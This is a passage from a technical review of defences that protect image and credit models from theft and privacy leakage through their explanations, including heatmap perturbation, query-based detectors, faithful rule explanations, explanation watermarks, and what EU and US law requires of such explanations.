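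Here L_ce is the cross-entropy loss, L_KL penalises changes in the predicted probabilities after masking, and L_var penalises differences between images in how far confidence falls. The aim is for the model to respond to masking in the same way on training records and on records outside the training set.

Across five datasets and seven heatmap methods, the attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 0.62–0.87 to 0.52–0.60. The protected model's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 42% on CIFAR-100, but by only one percentage point on GTSRB.

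TIER's usefulness tests were broader than DeepLeak's, and the results were less favourable. Faithfulness correlation, which measures how well a heatmap's values predict the change in score when pixels are removed, was between 0.00 and 0.11 for the undefended models and between −0.07 and 0.04 with TIER. Sharma and colleagues accept the lower values as a consequence of TIER's design, which trains the model to keep its prediction when the most important pixels are removed. A test that removes those pixels therefore has less to detect. However, the undefended values were already so close to zero that the measure could hardly show a large loss.

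They put more weight on cosine similarity, which treats two maps as long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them. It was above 0.80 for most methods, though SSIM was much lower. They conclude from the cosine similarity that the maps still point people to the right object.

| Method, on CIFAR-10 | Cosine similarity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.62 | −0.10 |
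| Grad-CAM++ | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Cosine similarity tends to be high when no values are negative. Two unrelated maps, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1, have an expected similarity of about 0.75, and the similarity is higher for maps with less variation. The 0.62 for Grad-CAM is poor by that standard. Some of the difference may come from retraining alone, which could be tested by training a second undefended network from another random seed.

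### Randomised top features in XRand

*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that protects the identity of the features a model relies on most. Attackers had used such features to design backdoor triggers, patterns that make a malware classifier pass a malicious file as safe. As described in the preprint, *XRand* (2022), the method first randomly disorders some of the top features in the combined explanation, then adjusts each individual explanation to fit the new order with as little distortion as possible. The randomisation satisfies local differential privacy, a formal limit, set by a number ε, on how much an answer reveals. Oksuz and colleagues note that nobody has validated the method against extraction, membership inference or inversion. It would also be awkward for customers who read only the top few features, since those are the ones it disorders.

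### Adaptive attackers and repeated answers

The studies differ in what they counted as a useful explanation and in how much the attacker could adjust to the defence.

| Study | Protects | Usefulness | Attacker's knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | User's input | Internal features of the image multiplied by each map | Trains on altered maps |
| Ben Hmida and colleagues | Training records | Change in sensitivity | Does not know the explanation settings |
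| Sharma and colleagues | Training records | Faithfulness, sufficiency, similarity to undefended maps | In an internal audit, trains on the defended model's own records |
| *XRand* | Top features | Explanation loss | Formal limit on what an answer reveals |

Sharma and colleagues' audit is a particularly demanding test because its classifier is trained on records known to be in or out of the defended model's training set. At the chosen settings, the classifier's accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.58 on four datasets. But its AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.69, so some membership information remained.

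An attacker can also request the same heatmap many times and average out any independent noise, as with noisy scores. Averaging a hundred copies reduces the noise to a tenth. Oksuz and colleagues list aggregating noisy explanations among the gaps in current testing, because many evaluations assume an attacker who doesn't adapt.

Repeating a request doesn't help an attacker against GNIME or TIER, because GNIME's generator has no random input and TIER adds no noise to its answers. The privacy guarantee of a mechanism such as *XRand*, however, weakens if the service randomises every answer afresh. Under the basic rule for combining differentially private answers, if each of ten answers limits privacy loss to ε, the combined limit is 10ε.

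DeepLeak's noise would average out over repeated queries if the service drew new noise for each one, but clipping and masking would remain. Those two steps alone reduced leakage for the input gradient from 5.48% to 0.13% in the GTSRB test, so the defence might keep much of its protection. An honest customer could also average away the noise, at 100 times the cost, but couldn't recover the weak values that masking had set to zero.

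## Designs that spare honest users, and what the law requires

GNIME, TIER and DeepLeak alter heatmaps for honest customers as well as attackers. Other researchers have tried to spare honest customers, mostly by giving false answers only to queries or accounts that look suspicious. None of them measured what happens to a heatmap when the service mistakes a customer for an attacker.

### Wrong answers for unfamiliar images

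Attackers seldom have images like those in the protected model's training set. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, used this to separate them from customers. Their service checks the highest class probability, p_max. A high value suggests a familiar kind of image, and the customer gets the true probabilities p. A low value suggests an unfamiliar one, and the service returns probabilities q from a second network, which the owner has trained to be wrong:

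ỹ = (1 − α)p + αq, where α = 1 / (1 + exp(1000 · (p_max − τ)))

The owner chooses the threshold τ. The factor of 1,000 makes the switch so sharp that α falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as p_max rises by less than 0.01.

On Flowers-17, the knockoff attack's clone reached 14.3% accuracy under this defence, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning. Honest users got about 91% accuracy with either defence, about seven percentage points below the undefended network's 98.2%.

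Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, trained five models instead of perturbing the outputs of one. All five learn to classify ordinary images correctly, and a second loss trains them to give different answers on unfamiliar images. A secret hash, which is a rule based on the image's content, determines which model answers. An attacker's training set therefore mixes contradictory answers from the five models.

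The clone's accuracy on Flowers-17 fell from 69.85% to 30.15%, and the protected model lost no accuracy. The ensemble was much less effective against attackers who start from a few genuine images and alter them slightly. On Fashion-MNIST, one such attack produced a clone with 72.34% accuracy, compared with 73.28% without the defence.

For an ordinary photograph, the owner can draw a clean heatmap from whichever model produced the label. But five networks can give the same label for different reasons, and the researchers didn't compare their heatmaps. Two similar photographs might get noticeably different heatmaps because they went to different models.

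### D-ADD judges the account

D-ADD, the 2025 defence by Mei and colleagues, analyses a customer's recent queries as a group. It uses each image's features, which are the numbers the network computes just before its final classification layer.

1. After training the model, the owner records the mean and covariance of the features for each class. The covariance describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together.
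2. The service keeps a window of the latest 16 or 32 queries from each account. A new account's window starts full of training images.
3. When a query arrives, the detector moves its features part of the way towards the average features of the classes the model considers likely. This makes allowance for honest photographs with an unusual background or resolution.
4. The query joins the window, and the detector groups the window by predicted class.
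5. For each class, the detector computes the squared Fréchet distance between the training features, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the account's features, with mean m and covariance S:

   d = ‖μ − m‖² + tr[Σ + S − 2(ΣS)^½]

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
6. The detector averages these distances, weighting each class by its share of the window.
7. If the average exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random answer. Otherwise it returns the true one.

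With a single feature, d is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the training cats have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A customer whose cats have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9 scores 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. An attacker whose "cats" are pictures of furniture, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, would score 4 + 1 = 5.

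The defence reduced the knockoff clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.11% to 12.42% (guessing gives 10%). It worked just as well against an attacker who used only labels, reducing the clone's accuracy from 89.01% to 10.24%, because the random answers include wrong labels. Mei and colleagues write that the protected model lost less than 0.1% accuracy in the worst case, but their results include losses of 0.28 points on MNIST and 0.37 on CIFAR-100.

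Their "false positive rate" of 0.03% for CIFAR-10 is the share of attack queries that the detector missed, because they count honest queries as positives. They measured it at a threshold that accepts 95% of honest queries, so the other 5% would be false alarms. For the tests on clones, they chose a different threshold to keep the loss of accuracy small.

Attackers can evade the detector by spreading their queries over many accounts. An attack that needs 50,000 queries, at 16 per account, would take 3,125 accounts. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and point out that providers often limit how many accounts one person can open.

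### Masked photographs may look like attacks

None of these three papers tests photographs with parts hidden, so we have to infer the effect on query-built heatmaps from how the detectors work. The inference is fairly direct for Adaptive Misinformation, because hiding important parts of a photograph usually lowers the highest class probability, and a low value triggers the false answer.

In the earlier cat example, suppose "cat" stays the most probable class throughout and the misleading network gives it 0.05 every time.

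| | True cat probability | Returned, τ = 0.60 | Returned, τ = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Head hidden | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Plant hidden | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Importance of the head | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Importance of the plant | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.65 |

At the lower threshold, the heatmap exaggerates the head's importance but still ranks the parts of the image correctly. At the higher threshold, the whole photograph triggers a false alarm, so the head appears irrelevant and the plant appears to be overwhelming evidence against "cat".

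Gradient heatmaps would be better preserved. Outside the narrow range where the switch happens, α hardly changes, so an image that passes the check keeps a practically clean map even if the owner computes it from the returned probability. An image that fails the check gets a map of the misleading network.

With the ensemble, a masked copy could go to a different model from the original. Kariyappa and colleagues designed the hash to ignore small changes such as rotation, and in their test most altered copies did go to the same model. But when an attacker averaged the answers to five altered copies of each image, the Flowers-17 clone improved from 30.15% to 54.78%. The researchers attribute this to answers from several models, so some copies must have gone to a different model. Covering a cat's head with a grey square might also send the image to a different model. Even if it didn't, a masked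 photograph is unfamiliar, and the models were trained to give different answers for unfamiliar images.

Masked copies of one photograph cause a different problem for D-ADD because they are too similar to each other. If 16 copies have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the one-feature example, the distance is 0.81, about 16 times the honest customer's. The contrast may be smaller in practice, because real features have hundreds of dimensions and 16 images give a poor estimate of their spread even for an honest customer. Still, Mei and colleagues say their detector could catch attackers who send many near-duplicates, which is what masking produces.

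The first few masked copies would get true answers, because the window still contains training images, but later ones would get random answers. If a customer moved a patch across the photograph row by row, the top of the heatmap might be right and the rest meaningless. Repeating the queries wouldn't help, since a random answer contains no information about the true score.

The defence could also disrupt the customer's ordinary work, because the alarm depends on all the queries in the window. Just after building a heatmap from masked scans, a clinic could get a random label for its next patient's scan, and perhaps for several more, until enough normal scans had entered the window.

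Services could avoid most of this by building the heatmap themselves. They would send the masked copies directly to the unaltered model, and the detector would receive only the original photograph.

### True explanations that reveal little

An explanation can also be true without revealing much to an attacker. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) developed a method called Faithful Defense that gives such explanations for models made of rules, such as "refuse the loan if income is below $5,000". Giving that rule as the reason reveals the model's decision for everyone whose income is below $5,000. Faithful Defense might instead give a 19-year-old applicant the reason "Your income is below $5,000 and you are 20 or younger." The model refuses everyone who fits that description, so the reason is true, but it reveals the decision for far fewer people.

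Let r be the set of conditions in a rule that the applicant satisfies. An explanation e is faithful if it contains all of r, and it may add other conditions that are true of the applicant. Within a limit on the number of conditions, the method chooses the additions so that e describes as few people in the training data as possible. A simple algorithm that adds conditions one at a time, most restrictive first, is guaranteed to exclude at least 63% as many people as the best possible choice. If an earlier explanation fits a new applicant, the service reuses it and reveals nothing new.

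Zhong and colleagues tested Faithful Defense on three credit datasets with attackers who could make 2,000 queries. On two datasets, the attackers' clones were usually less accurate than when the service revealed the full rule, and sometimes the explanations helped the attackers barely more than giving no explanation. The benefit was less clear on the third. The explanations were never wrong about the model's decisions, whereas rules taken from LIME wrongly predicted a refusal for 3% to 20% of the applicants the model would have accepted. However, an attacker can build true rules directly into the clone, and after about 1,000 queries Faithful Defense sometimes protected the model slightly less well than LIME did.

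The method doesn't transfer easily to heatmaps, because a rule applies to everyone who fits it, while a heatmap gives the importance of regions in only one image. Zhong and colleagues left Shapley values out of their comparison for this reason.

The closest equivalent for images would be a set of pixels that guarantees the label whatever the rest of the picture contains. If a cat's head is enough to guarantee the label "cat", the head and body together are also enough, and they match fewer photographs. The owner could therefore reveal less by highlighting more, but at the extreme the map would highlight the entire photograph, and the guarantee would hold but be useless. Such a guarantee would also be hard to prove for a deep network, because the owner would have to consider every possible background. These are inferences, since the experiments covered only rules.

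### A watermark hidden in a heatmap

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying a model, but it may help the owner prove a theft afterwards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation as a Watermark*, hide the mark in the heatmap of one secret image, the trigger. They divide the trigger into k parts and assign each part a target of +1 or −1. They then fine-tune the model so that parts with a target of +1 support the correct label and parts with −1 count against it. The watermark loss is

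Σ max(0, ε − EᵢWᵢ)

where Wᵢ is the target for part i, Eᵢ is its importance and ε is 0.01. If the target is +1 and the importance is 0.004, the loss is 0.006. An importance of −0.02 has a loss of 0.03. The ordinary classification loss stays in place, so the model still labels the trigger correctly.

To check a suspicious service, the owner builds a LIME-style heatmap from masked copies of the trigger and records the signs of its values. A statistical test then compares those signs with the targets.

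The test recovered the whole of a 64-part mark from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell only from 90.54% to between 90.37% and 90.53%. Marks with 1,024 parts reduced accuracy more on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 76.38% to 72.84% in the worst case. About 89% of the signs survived when an attacker tried to overwrite the mark or train the model to forget it.

These attackers started with a copy of the watermarked network itself, and Shao and colleagues did not test a clone trained on answers to queries. Such a clone never sees the trigger, so it may not inherit the trigger's strange heatmap. The thief could also perturb the stolen model's outputs. Reverse Sigmoid, for example, would flip some of the signs when the model is very confident. If the thief returns only labels, the owner can still recover most of a 256-part mark (94.5% of the signs in the best test), but that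 took 4,096 masked copies.

The watermark should do little harm to honest users, because the false heatmap belongs to an image that only the owner has. But the researchers measured harm by accuracy and didn't compare heatmaps of ordinary photographs before and after fine-tuning, which would have been a simple test.

### What Google and Amazon compute

Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, name Amazon SageMaker Clarify and Google's Explainable AI as examples of platforms that now supply explanations. Both mainly explain models that customers have built or uploaded, so the person asking for the heatmap is usually the model's owner, and the platform has little reason to mislead them.

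According to its 2025 documentation, Google offered three methods for computing feature attributions: Sampled Shapley, Integrated Gradients and XRAI. Sampled Shapley estimates Shapley values from a random sample of feature orderings, and XRAI combines Integrated Gradients results into regions. Google returned an estimate of the approximation error with the attributions. Its image overlays hid weaker attributions by default, but customers could change the cutoff.

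Amazon's documentation from the same period describes Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model to the scores of masked inputs. For photographs, Clarify divides the image into segments of similar pixels and hides different combinations of them. It sends the masked images to a temporary copy of the customer's model, so they never reach the live service.

Neither company's documentation appears to mention altering attributions to prevent copying. A heatmap could still be perturbed, because a customer who resells predictions can add their own defence. If the customer builds Reverse Sigmoid into the uploaded model, Clarify will compute its attributions from the distorted scores.

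### What European law asks for

The laws discussed here impose duties when a model helps to make an important decision about a person. Most heatmaps have nothing to do with these duties, and none of the laws requires a heatmap.

Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made without real human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. This may also cover companies that only sell scores, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

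In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice said that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

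Under the same ruling, a company can't refuse an explanation simply by calling its model a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

An owner who fears copying therefore has a lawful way to ask to reveal less, but nothing in the ruling suggests that the owner may reveal something false. A heatmap whose values are slightly changed but stay in the same order might still describe the principles actually applied, while one with the order reversed plainly wouldn't. The Court hasn't considered a deliberately altered explanation, so the line between these cases is unsettled.

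The Court's suggestion about different data is essentially a counterfactual, and noise can make counterfactuals much less effective. Ezzeddine and colleagues added differential privacy to a network that generates counterfactuals for a model of house prices. Following the suggested change raised the probability of the desired result by an average of 0.488 without noise, but by only 0.055 at the highest noise level. A person who received such advice about a loan could follow it exactly and still be very unlikely to get a different answer. With noise, clones made with 1,000 queries still agreed with the protected model on about 72% of test cases, compared with 80% without it.

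The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for credit scoring and hiring. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for that organisation to interpret its output. A provider who secretly perturbed the scores or heatmaps would have trouble doing that. Article 15 also gives providers a reason to defend their models, because it requires protection, where appropriate, against attacks on a system's confidentiality, but the Act doesn't specify how to reconcile this protection with the transparency duties.

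Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as many medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so lawyers may disagree about when it takes effect.

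### What American credit law asks for

American credit law is more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered and may not leave out a principal reason. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

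A defence that changed only the lower-ranked features in an explanation could probably satisfy these rules, but XRand, which scrambles the top features, would have more difficulty.

Faithful Defense is a harder case. If the model's rule uses only income, a notice that also mentions age names a factor the lender didn't consider. Mentioning age might also alarm the applicant, since the same Act restricts its use in credit decisions. Zhong and colleagues argue that the lender could split the income rule into one for younger applicants and one for older applicants, which would make age part of the model without changing any decision. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that argument. A lender could avoid the problem by adding only conditions that the model uses elsewhere and the law allows, though these would still not be reasons for that particular refusal.

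Perturbed probabilities can also create a problem that no heatmap of the original model would reveal. Suppose a lender buys scores from another company and approves applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.60. An applicant's unperturbed score is 0.67, but the seller's defence returns 0.52. The defence preserves the label, since "will repay" is still the more probable class, yet the lender refuses the loan. A heatmap of the original model might correctly show that income and payment history supported the applicant, but the refusal was caused by the perturbation, which the lender may not know about.
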